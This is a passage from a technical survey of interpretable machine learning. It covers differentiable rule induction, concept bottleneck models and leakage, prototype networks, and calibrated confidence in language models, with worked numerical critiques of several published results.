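According to Johnson and colleagues, some symbolic learners can handle lists, number systems, recursive rules and relations among any number of objects, but most differentiable learners cannot. Metagol, a symbolic learner, can solve a chess problem that involves three-place relations, which ∂ILP cannot express. But on the 20 tasks that Evans and Grefenstette chose, ∂ILP found every rule in at least some runs, while Metagol found 17. On the other three, cycles in the data sent Metagol into an infinite loop.

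Popper, a newer symbolic learner, proposes a program, tests it and uses each failure to narrow the search. If the clause grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y) gives a wrong answer, every program that contains it will give the same wrong answer, so Popper can skip them all. It does not need to hold these programs in memory or use a gradient to guide the search.

According to Johnson and colleagues, the speed of symbolic learners depends heavily on the limits the user sets on the rules, and setting these well takes expertise. These learners often struggle with large amounts of noisy background knowledge, and they generally need symbols as input, so they can't learn directly from pixels.

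Another option is to join a neural network to a separate symbolic solver, as DeepProbLog and NeurASP do. Mejri (2026), in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, describes the solvers in both as non-differentiable, but this does not stop all learning by gradient. Suppose that a network reads two digits and the only label is their sum, 3. The solver lists the four ways to reach 3, and the probability of the label is

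p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0),

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two digits. This sum has a derivative, so the label can train the digit reader. The solver's own search has none, so this derivative cannot create a new clause. Such a system keeps the full language of its solver, but its rules have to come from a person or from a discrete search.

### Rules without templates

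A neural disjunctive normal form (DNF) model also avoids storing every candidate. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. One layer computes the ANDs, each the body of a rule, and the next layer combines them with OR. The weights encode which atoms belong to each body.

For relational data, the designer first fixes the number of variables and lists the atoms that could connect them. With X, Y and Z and the relations "mother" and "father", there are 12 such atoms, excluding those that relate a variable to itself. Each assignment of people to the variables gives one row of training data, which holds the truth values of the 12 atoms. This step is called propositionalisation.

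*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses this approach to learn rules without templates. It gives each atom in each body three probabilities, for including it, including its negation and leaving it out. With 12 atoms, 36 weights cover 3¹², or 531,441, possible bodies. The difficulty becomes the size of the data instead of the number of possible rules, because three variables and 100 people give up to a million rows, but training can process these in batches.

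ANDRE computes AND as a weighted average in which low values get nearly all the weight, so the values of long rules don't shrink towards zero as they do with products. In an ablation test, it reached 92% accuracy, compared with 76% for products. However, like the Gödel AND, this average sends nearly all the gradient to the lowest condition. For two conditions at 0.5 and 0.8, with the sharpness that Sharifi and colleagues used, the derivatives are about 1.01 and −0.01. Because the second is negative, making that condition truer makes the AND slightly less true.

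ANDRE uses its loss to discourage some of the rules that a template would forbid. One penalty applies when a variable in the head is missing from the body. Another applies to extra variables such as Z and is lowest when the variable appears in no atoms or in two. It rises again beyond two, which discourages rules in which one person links three relations. The designer has set preferences instead of firm limits, but those preferences still influence the explanations.

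ANDRE found fully accurate rules for all ten classical tasks in its comparison. Sharifi and colleagues list ∂ILP as failing completely on one of these tasks, "even", but Evans and Grefenstette reported that it learned the same concept in 100% of runs with one template and 48.5% with another. On artificial data with uncertain inputs and wrong labels, ANDRE recovered 9 of 14 true rules and averaged 71% to 75% accuracy, while DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner, averaged 48% to 61%. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that ANDRE suits fairly shallow rules and that propositionalisation may lose some structure in large networks of relations.

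### Rules from raw sequences

The image experiments with ∂ILP relied on a classifier already trained on labelled digits. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026) call this "explicit label leakage", meaning that training uses labels for the parts of the input. The term does not refer to information passing secretly through an explanation.

Their system, NeurRL, needs only a class label for each whole sequence, such as a heartbeat recording. It cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces, compresses each piece with an autoencoder and groups similar pieces into clusters. Each cluster is a "pattern", and the system also notes which region of the sequence a piece comes from. A neural DNF layer then learns rules such as

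abnormal ← pattern₁(X), region₀(X), pattern₄(Y), region₂(Y).

In words, the recording is abnormal if pattern 1 occurs in the first region and pattern 4 in the third.

In the underlying logic, the weights of a rule's conditions add up to 1, and the rule applies if the weighted sum of their truth values reaches 1. With three equal weights, two true conditions give only 0.67, so all three must be true. Training uses a smooth version of this threshold.

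After separate pre-training without labels, the clusters and the rules train together, so the class labels can also adjust the patterns. Gao and colleagues argue that this feedback helps keep very different pieces out of the same cluster.

Each variable appears in one pattern and one region, and no condition connects X to Y, so the rules are less relational than they look. A rule can require two patterns in particular regions, but it can't state that one directly follows the other wherever they occur. This limit comes from the chosen rule format rather than from differentiability, since a relation such as "follows" could also have a soft truth value.

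### Branches and cycles

Several differentiable learners handle much larger datasets than ∂ILP by allowing only rules that form chains. The grandparent rule is a chain, because it leads from X to Z and from Z to Y. But "X is a grandparent of Y through a parent Z who has a brother W" is not, because Z appears in three atoms. Johnson and colleagues designed GLIDR to learn branching rules like this one, as well as rules with cycles.

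GLIDR fixes the number of variables and puts a slot between each pair. Each slot holds a mixture of all the relations, their inverses and a "no condition" option. Four variables give six slots, and a family dataset with 12 relations gives 25 options per slot, so 150 weights describe 25⁶, or about 244 million, possible rules. Unlike ∂ILP, GLIDR does not need to write out these candidates one by one.

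To test whether a rule holds for two people, GLIDR gives every variable a score for every object. X and Y each start with a score of 1 for their own person and 0 for everyone else, and the other variables start with a score of 1 for everyone. Each variable then sends messages through the slots about which objects its neighbours could be, and each neighbour keeps the minimum of its old score and the messages. The messages run forwards and backwards several times. If any variable has no plausible object left, the rule fails for that pair.

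For definite rules without cycles, this method can be exact. If a rule has cycles, the method can accept it even when it is false. Suppose a rule requires a ring of three people, each admiring the next, and the data contains only a ring of six. Everyone in the ring of six admires somebody and is admired by somebody, so every local check succeeds, although no ring of three exists. Finding the error requires trying particular people and backtracking, which GLIDR does not do.

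GLIDR's recursion is also limited. A rule for "ancestor" can use "ancestor" in its body, but GLIDR only looks up stored facts and never applies the rule to its own conclusions. It also has to test each possible answer separately. Ranking the answers for a dataset with 14,541 objects took about 40 hours on four large graphics processors.

The rules that a person reads perform considerably worse than the soft model. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The last column shows the best result among other rule learners that do not store a learned description of each object.

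| Dataset | GLIDR, soft | GLIDR, extracted rules | Best other rule learner, mostly soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Alyawarra kinship terms | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Medical terms | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Johnson and colleagues emphasise how often the correct answer was ranked first, a measure on which GLIDR looks stronger. They report 87.8% for the soft model on the medical terms. Each first place contributes 1 to the mean reciprocal rank, so the mean should be at least 0.878 and could not be as low as 0.81. The two figures can't come from the same rankings, so comparisons with other systems are uncertain. Both measures show the drop after extraction.

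One extracted rule shows how a mixture can become a poor explanation:

niece(X, Y) ← niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z).

Because the soft model had divided the weight in one slot between "aunt" and "uncle", the extraction joined them with "or". But the last condition requires Y to be a brother, so the rule never works for aunts. This discretisation gap comes from the same relaxation that saves GLIDR a lot of memory.

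Johnson and colleagues also trained GLIDR together with an image network, without the fixed classifier that ∂ILP had used. The network learned its own relations between small patches of a handwritten digit, and GLIDR learned a rule for each digit. With 8 relations and 8 properties, the F1 was 0.79, and with 32 of each it was 0.88. One relation linked the left and right edges of vertical strokes, and the rule for "1" used it. The researchers had to work out what this relation meant, because the network doesn't name the relations it learns.

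### What a differentiable program can represent

Mejri's theorem concerns a simpler kind of logic program, the definite Horn program, which contains rules such as "if a and b, then c", without negation. Mejri's version also has no variables, so "parent(ann, bob)" would be a single indivisible statement. According to the theorem, one differentiable network design can reproduce forward chaining for every such program.

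The network gives each statement a value between 0 and 1. For a rule with n conditions, it adds up the conditions' values and uses a steep sigmoid to compare the sum with n − ½. If the rule applies, the value of its conclusion rises. Mejri gives a formula that turns any program into weights. In its standard form, the theorem requires that at most 100 rules share a conclusion and that 4kMe^(−η) is at most 1. Here k is the greatest number of conditions in a rule, M is the number of statements and η sets the size of the weights. Larger constants can relax both limits.

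Even then, the result holds only for a limited number of steps. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, so every false statement gains a little value at each step, and eventually every statement counts as true. Mejri calculates that the result holds for at least 99 steps when up to 100 rules share a conclusion, and for about 360,000 steps when no more than 10 do.

The proof underestimates this drift because it treats the gain per step as constant, but false statements that have gained value also help to trigger other rules. If there are 101 statements, each implied by each of the other 100, and no starting facts, nothing follows, so every value should stay below ½. By Mejri's formulas, the values are 0.007 after one step, 0.03 after two, 0.45 after three and almost 1 after four. With 11 statements arranged the same way, the safe period is about 23,000 steps instead of 360,000. The theorem is therefore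 false as stated, although a shorter period would still be ample for many programs. In Mejri's tests, which had at most 16 rules per conclusion, the network made no errors in 2,000 cases and needed no more than 32 steps.

Applying the construction to relations would bring back the memory problem. For 100 people, there are about 30,000 possible statements, and the two short clauses for great-grandparents become two million separate rules when written without variables. The network would store two weights for each combination of rule and statement, or 120 billion weights. Each conclusion would also have 100 rules, one for each possible Z, which is the most the standard form allows.

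The theorem covers only what the network can represent, and Mejri states that gradient descent may not find the right weights. When Mejri trained the network on artificial programs, the learned weights were far from those given by the formula and did not match the conditions of the true rules, though the network could still predict well on unfamiliar cases. A network that can represent a readable program may therefore learn to give the right answers with weights from which nobody can read the rules.

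## Concepts and prototypes: an interpretable layer in the middle of the network

When ∂ILP learned to classify an image of 0 as "9", its rules were correct but its symbols misled the reader. One remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. A concept bottleneck does this with a middle layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "has wings", and the network predicts only from those units. SENN learned its own concepts instead, so readers had to work out what they meant. A prototype network uses examples in its middle layer and predicts from how closely the input resembles them.

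### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An encoder g turns the input x into a score for each concept, and a head f predicts the class y from those scores. Every training example needs labels c for its concepts as well as a class. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the three ways of training as follows:

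- In independent training, g minimises L_c(g(x), c) and f minimises L_y(f(c), y), so the head learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, and f then minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y) on the finished encoder's predictions.
- In joint training, g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y), where λ sets the weight of the concept labels.

Only joint training of the concept encoder and the head has to be end-to-end differentiable. Unlike the selectors in earlier sections, the encoder has its own labels and can learn from them without a gradient from the head.

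The main attraction of the design is that people can correct it. If a bird classifier misses the wings in a photograph, an expert can set "has wings" to 1 and the head will compute a new prediction. This works only if the head's "has wings" input represents what the expert means by the phrase.

### How a soft score can carry a class label

Joint training needs soft concept scores, because a score rounded to 0 or 1 passes no gradient from L_y to the encoder. But a soft score can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose four species all have wings, and the encoder gives them scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the concept is 100% accurate and a reader sees "has wings" for all four, but the head can still tell the species apart by their scores.

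Even a linear head can identify the species from the concept score s. If the head gives the species with code μ the score 2000μs − 1000μ², the right species always scores 10 higher than the next best, which makes the prediction almost certain.

With the usual concept loss, −log s, the code's four scores give an average loss of 0.30, while a score of 0.9 for every bird would give 0.11. But the code also reduces the class loss from log 4 = 1.39, the loss for guessing among four species, to nearly zero, so it lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 7. A larger λ does not solve the problem, because the encoder can move the scores closer together, to 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. This version lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 90, although the head then needs much larger weights to tell the scores apart.

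*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognises men by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Parisini and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records, so the model may encode this information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

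Keeping the task gradient away from the encoder doesn't fully prevent leakage. In sequential training, the encoder might still score wings at 0.95 for gulls, which people often photograph in flight, and at 0.7 for ducks. The head can learn to use that difference to tell gulls from ducks. According to Parisini and colleagues, earlier work found similar leakage in sequential and joint training.

### Measuring the leakage

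Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(a, b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. If H(y) is the uncertainty about the class to begin with, their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the learned score and c_i the true label. For the four winged species, the true label is always 1 and carries no information about the species, while the learned score identifies it completely. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much more the learned concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

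Leakage may not show up in accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of jointly trained models with almost identical accuracy on both concepts and task, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The table's figures after correction are derived from the losses they reported. "Logit" models use unbounded concept scores instead of probabilities.

| Synthetic dataset | Model | Task accuracy | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
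|---|---|---|---|
| Table with three concepts | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.0% | 100% |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.1% | 70% |
| Simple flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 96.5% | 100% |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 96.5% | 86% |
| Rendered solid shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 33% |

In the last row, a model with perfect accuracy on both labels and concepts gets two thirds of its answers wrong when the true concept values replace its predicted ones. The new leakage score predicted this kind of accuracy loss on all eight datasets tested, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

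Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear head a task that was not linear in the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage, but it levelled off above zero, and beyond about λ = 10 the models often learned the task badly or leaked more again. Much of the leakage therefore comes from a concept list that is too short or a head that is too simple, and the gradient lets the encoder compensate for both.

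*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* tests for leakage using the concepts whose true labels correlate most weakly with the class. It trains one simple classifier on those labels and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, and takes the difference in F1 as the leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels reveal nothing about an image or its class, so a model that still beats chance (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100) must be passing class information through the concept layer by some other means.

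### Binary, linked and embedded concepts

The strictest remedy is to use binary concepts and train the two parts independently. The head then learns only what the true labels mean, and rounding removes the intermediate values that could carry a code. The leakage scores of such models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset that Parisini and colleagues tried, and corrections steadily raised the models' accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), describing a 2021 study, reports the opposite, that binary concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. Rounding alone does not rule out leakage, because a jointly trained encoder with a gradient estimator could still use 20 binary concepts as a 20-bit code, although it would get some of the concepts wrong.

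With binary concepts, a model can be only as accurate as its concept list allows. On a standard set of bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes, a head trained on all the true attributes reached 100% accuracy. Removing many of them lowered accuracy to 84%, a loss unrelated to gradients.

Binary concepts also discard the encoder's uncertainty about how concepts occur together. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts in order, each from the image and the concepts before it. If the model gives "wings" a probability of 30%, and "feathers" 90% with wings and 20% without, its overall probability for feathers is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. When a person confirms the wings, this rises to 90% without a second correction. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues,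 2024) learns how the concept scores vary together, so that correcting any concept similarly updates the others, whatever their order.

Such links might open a new route for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose model also learns dependencies between concepts, found no sign of this in the shuffled-label test.

Concept embedding models instead make each concept richer by giving it two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The head receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's score. Only the score has a label, so the vectors can hold anything that helps the prediction. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts left the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged, which suggests that their predictions depended little on the named concepts.

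Concept embedding models can still respond well to correction, because their training replaces some predicted concepts with the true ones. But on two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's true state carried more information about the class than the vector for its false state. Correcting a concept may then help simply because it switches the head to the more informative vector. A good response to correction therefore does not rule out leakage, although a bad response proves it in an ordinary bottleneck.

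### Side channels

A side channel adds unnamed units beside the named concepts and lets the head use both. This recovers the accuracy lost by using a short concept list, without forcing the extra information into the named concepts. However, the head may depend mostly on the unnamed units.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by replacing the side channel with values that do not depend on the input. The share of predictions that stay the same is the model's independence score. (They give an example in which a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs is accurate to within 2 points, but the inequality they use gives about 4.)

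Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the concepts were enough for the task and the head was flexible enough to use them. Joint training does not favour the named concepts over the side channel if both reduce the loss. Debot and Marra therefore penalise the difference between predictions made with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicted from photographs whether celebrities looked young, the penalty shifted the large weights from unnamed units to concepts such as "grey hair". Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalised models also improved more when people corrected their concepts.

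The penalty can't make up for a head that is too simple. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head can't compute this from the two concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". When the task was to add two handwritten digits, linear heads were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The concepts were complete and every step had a gradient, so the problem was the choice of a head simple enough for people to read.

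### A language model with a concept layer

The largest model of this kind so far is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set five conditions for its explanations:

1. **Nativeness.** The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement.** The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what will happen if someone changes those variables.
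3. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for such changes.
4. **Interpretation.** The human description of each variable is accurate.
5. **Coverage.** The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

Concept leakage violates only the fourth condition. If the variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, its effect on the output may still be exactly as predicted, but the label is incomplete.

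The concept layer sits just before the linear head that scores the possible words. It splits the network's internal state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each of 33,732 named concepts has a vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors weighted by their activations. The part û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Since the head is linear, a word's score is the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. In the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each word.

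This sum is exact because ε is defined as the difference, so it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. In normal use, the layer outputs the same h it receives. Whether the explanation means anything depends on the training losses, which train the activations to match concept labels, shrink the remainder, and reduce the information shared between the named and unnamed parts.

The labels came from an automatic system that marked short passages of text, so they don't show which words express a concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is its activation at word t. This probability has a gradient for every word. But 100 words with an activation of 0.02 each give a probability of 87%, so a concept can count as present even if no single word clearly expresses it.

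Madsen and colleagues also borrowed from independent training. At first the head received only true concepts, but their share then fell to half for the rest of pretraining. In a test on a smaller model, letting the share fall to zero left language ability unchanged but damaged the concepts. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words each concept favoured matched the concept's name, and the average stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. This is the clearest evidence here that the gradient from the main task can spoil a concept's meaning without changing the accuracy.

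### How much the layer explains and costs

| Measure for Steerling-8B | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word scores from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The first row makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. It counts unnamed concepts, which a person can't interpret without further work. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts cancel out and the whole score of 1 comes from the remainder, yet the concepts' measured share is 10/11, or 91%.

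Dropping the remainder would force every prediction through the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The two versions were equally differentiable. Accuracy was lower because the two concept sums alone had to represent the language model's state, and Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

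A vector for each concept should make the model easy to control. Madsen and colleagues steered it towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the internal state. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered. Steering expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). The third condition failed because training had not included such changes to the internal state. The next stage included four short training phases with added concept vectors. Steering then scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for text quality, which was still below the 1.59 from the earlier prompts.

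To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer shifted the scaling curves by a small, fixed amount, so the gap did not grow with model size. Their concept measures also improved with scale. They acknowledge that the curves for models with concepts are probably too steep, because the fixed list of concepts takes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Extrapolating from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

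On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and LLaMA3 8B scored 55.4%. No version of Steerling-8B without concepts exists, so these comparisons also reflect differences in data and training. The matched small models are better evidence about the effect of the concept layer.

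### Prototypes that have to be real images

Ji and colleagues treat prototype networks, which predict by comparing the input with representative cases, as a separate class. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Its explanation for classifying a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow might be that the head looks like the head in one training photograph and the wing looks like the wing in another. Training the network doesn't require anyone to label the heads or wings.

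Inside the network, a prototype is a list of numbers that gradient descent can adjust freely. The result usually corresponds to no image at all, so there is nothing to show the reader. Choosing a real image patch is a discrete step, so ProtoPNet alternates between training and search:

1. Gradient descent trains the image layers and the prototypes, while the final layer stays fixed. The loss rewards correct predictions, pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes.
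2. A search through the training images of each prototype's class finds the patch whose internal representation is closest, and the prototype takes on exactly that representation.
3. With everything else fixed, the final layer learns how much weight to give each prototype.

The second step is called projection. The finished network uses the projected prototypes, so there is no discretisation gap between the examples it shows and those it uses. The search also takes less compute than searching for rules or feature sets, because it goes through the existing patches only once.

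However, projection may change predictions. If d is the distance between a prototype and the closest patch of the new image, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 1.61, and if projection increases the distance to 0.6, the similarity falls to 1.33.

The 2019 paper proves a condition under which projection does not change a correct prediction. The proof assumes that every class has m prototypes, that they count only towards their own class's score, and that projection does not change which patch of the new image is closest to each prototype. It also limits how far each prototype may move relative to its distance from that patch, with the limit set by a number δ between 0 and 1. Projection then lowers the correct class's score by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) and raises any other class's score by no more than that. The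 prediction stays the same if the top two scores are at least twice this amount apart before projection.

With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is between 13.9 and 16.2, whatever the value of δ. This is far larger than necessary when prototypes barely move. For δ = 0.1, the formula requires a gap of 14.7, but working directly from the limits on the distances gives about 2. Predictions can therefore stay the same after projection in many cases that the published condition does not cover.

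On the same bird dataset, how ProtoPNet's accuracy compared with an ordinary network's depended on which of six image networks it was built on. It ranged from 2.9 points higher with VGG-19 (78.0% against 75.1%) to 3.5 points lower with ResNet-152 (78.0% against 81.5%). These differences reflect the whole design, so the effect of projection alone may be smaller or larger.

A real image does not guarantee a meaningful comparison. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, altered photographs in ways people could hardly see, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's belly. JPEG compression also changed the similarities. The network compares internal representations of image patches, and these can be close because of colour, texture or compression marks when a person would look at shape. The explanation is faithful in that the similarity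 determined the score, but the picture does not show what the similarity consists of. Projection can't fix this, because it selects the nearest image by the same internal distance.

For graphs such as molecules, even the search is hard, because the natural prototype is a group of connected atoms and the number of such groups grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. ProtGNN (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a training subgraph close to each prototype, removing atoms step by step and mostly exploring the promising branches. This search may miss the closest subgraph, and a better gradient would not prevent that.

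### Prototypes without projection

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that predict the next word, and dropped projection. Its model, PRISM, compares its internal state with every prototype, keeps the few most similar, and adds up their vectors. As in Steerling-8B, a remainder makes up the difference. Two extra losses draw each prototype towards the nearest real context and each context towards the nearest prototype, so the whole model can train end to end.

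Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster and show the reader several contexts near it, because copying a single context would tie the prototype to one continuation. Unlike a photograph of a sparrow, which has one correct label, a half-finished sentence has many possible continuations, of which the training text contains only one.

In models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's average accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower than that of matching ordinary models, and sometimes higher. In the scaling runs, the average similarity between prototypes and their nearest real contexts was typically between 0.94 and 1, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At 0.94 they are about 20 degrees apart, so the contexts shown can differ noticeably from the prototype the model used. ProtoPNet's projection removes that difference.

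Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an already trained language model. The explanations were usable, but the prototypes were cleanest when the whole model learned with them from the start. Joint training improved the explanations here, though it often made them worse in concept bottlenecks. Training can make a concept's fixed name false, whereas a prototype gets its description only after training, from the examples that end up near it.

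## Explanations written in words

A prototype shows the reader a similar example but does not explain how it is similar. A sentence can explain this, and it can also name a cause, state an exception or carry an argument through several steps. Sentences can therefore express more kinds of explanation than masks, rules or concepts. They are also hard to backpropagate through, because every word is a discrete choice from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

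### Why a sampled word has no useful gradient

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word, drawing one at random and repeating. Suppose a model has just given a wrong answer and must write down how confident it is. It writes "0.9" with probability p = 0.6 and "0.5" otherwise. To make the draw, the computer takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes "0.9" if u is below p. If u is 0.3, the model writes "0.9", and it would still do so if training moved p to 0.59 or 0.61. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the word the same, but if u is very close to p, it can replace the whole word.

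The expected loss depends on p, as it did for the random gate. Suppose the answer was wrong, so the loss is the squared confidence. Then "0.9" gives a loss of 0.81 and "0.5" gives a loss of 0.25. With p = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Its slope with respect to p is 0.56, but differentiating through the draw always gives 0.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that "[a] sampled report admits no unbiased pathwise gradient estimator". A pathwise estimator differentiates through the draw itself. The proof writes the sampled text as a function of the parameters and random noise. With the noise held fixed, the number read from the text can take only finitely many values, so it stays constant except where it jumps, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. But the true gradient is not zero if two possible reports have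 different losses and training can shift probability from one to the other.

The proof does not rule out REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient from sampled texts. Computing the gradient exactly would require the loss for every possible text. This is easy when the only possible explanations are two numbers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words.

### Confidence as text and as a continuous number

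Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, avoids sampling the confidence. The model solves a problem, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its solution, and then reaches a slot with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. CREDO does not draw either token. It computes the confidence from their scores z_H and z_L:

c = σ(z_H − z_L).

Scores of z_H = 2.0 and z_L = 0.5 give a confidence c of 0.82. The loss is (c − t)², where the target t is the average of this attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. If this attempt was wrong and half of the eight were right, t is 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_H − z_L is then 2(c − t) · c(1 − c) = 0.17, so gradient descent lowers the confidence directly.

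Computing the confidence also avoids the extra loss that comes from sampling it. Under a squared loss, a randomly varying report has a higher expected loss than its average would, by exactly its variance. In the earlier example, the average report of 0.74 would have a loss of 0.548, and the variance of 0.038 raises the expected loss to 0.586.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table shows results from one random seed. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last column shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

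| How the model reports confidence | How training reaches it | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written as text | Not trained for calibration | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| Number written as text (RLCR) | Reward | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Number written as text (DCPO) | Reward | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| Average over the probabilities of the digits | Gradient | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
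| Two reserved tokens | Reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Two reserved tokens (CREDO) | Gradient | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Separate output added to the model | Gradient | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

The average over the digits provided both a continuous report and a direct gradient but still did badly, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a weaker training signal from the digits. The separate output came close to CREDO's calibration even though it played no part in training the model to solve problems, so most of the gain in calibration seems to need a direct gradient and a suitable place to read the confidence from, but not joint training. CREDO's higher accuracy comes partly from another feature, which gives more weight to attempts whose result differed from the stated confidence.

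Models that write their confidence as text also tend to repeat the same few numbers. On the mathematics problems, the trained models that did this gave a user between 15 and 22 thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, while CREDO gave 372.

The method works because a confidence is already a quantity. No part of a reason such as "the first sentence doesn't mention a daughter" could be replaced by a single number. CREDO still samples its written analysis of possible mistakes as text, and still relies on a reward to train it.

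### Explaining before or after the prediction

Camburu distinguishes two designs. A predict-then-explain model computes its label first and then writes an explanation, so the label does not depend on the text. Gradients can reach every parameter in such a model, but only because the words come after the prediction. An explain-then-predict model writes the explanation first and predicts the label from it. Sampling words is not differentiable, so it blocks the gradient from the label's loss to the part of the model that wrote them.

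A language model writes a chain of thought, its working, before its answer. But it still has the question when it produces the answer, so it can answer partly from the question and leave an important influence out of the chain of thought. A stricter version gives the predictor only the explanation, much as FRESH gives its second classifier only the extracted words.

Even then, the wording of an explanation can reveal the label regardless of its content. Camburu's data, described below, concerns whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its explanations use stock phrases, such as "just because … doesn't mean …" when the second sentence might or might not be true. A predictor could learn to predict the label from the phrase without using the reason it introduces.

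### Imitating explanations that already exist

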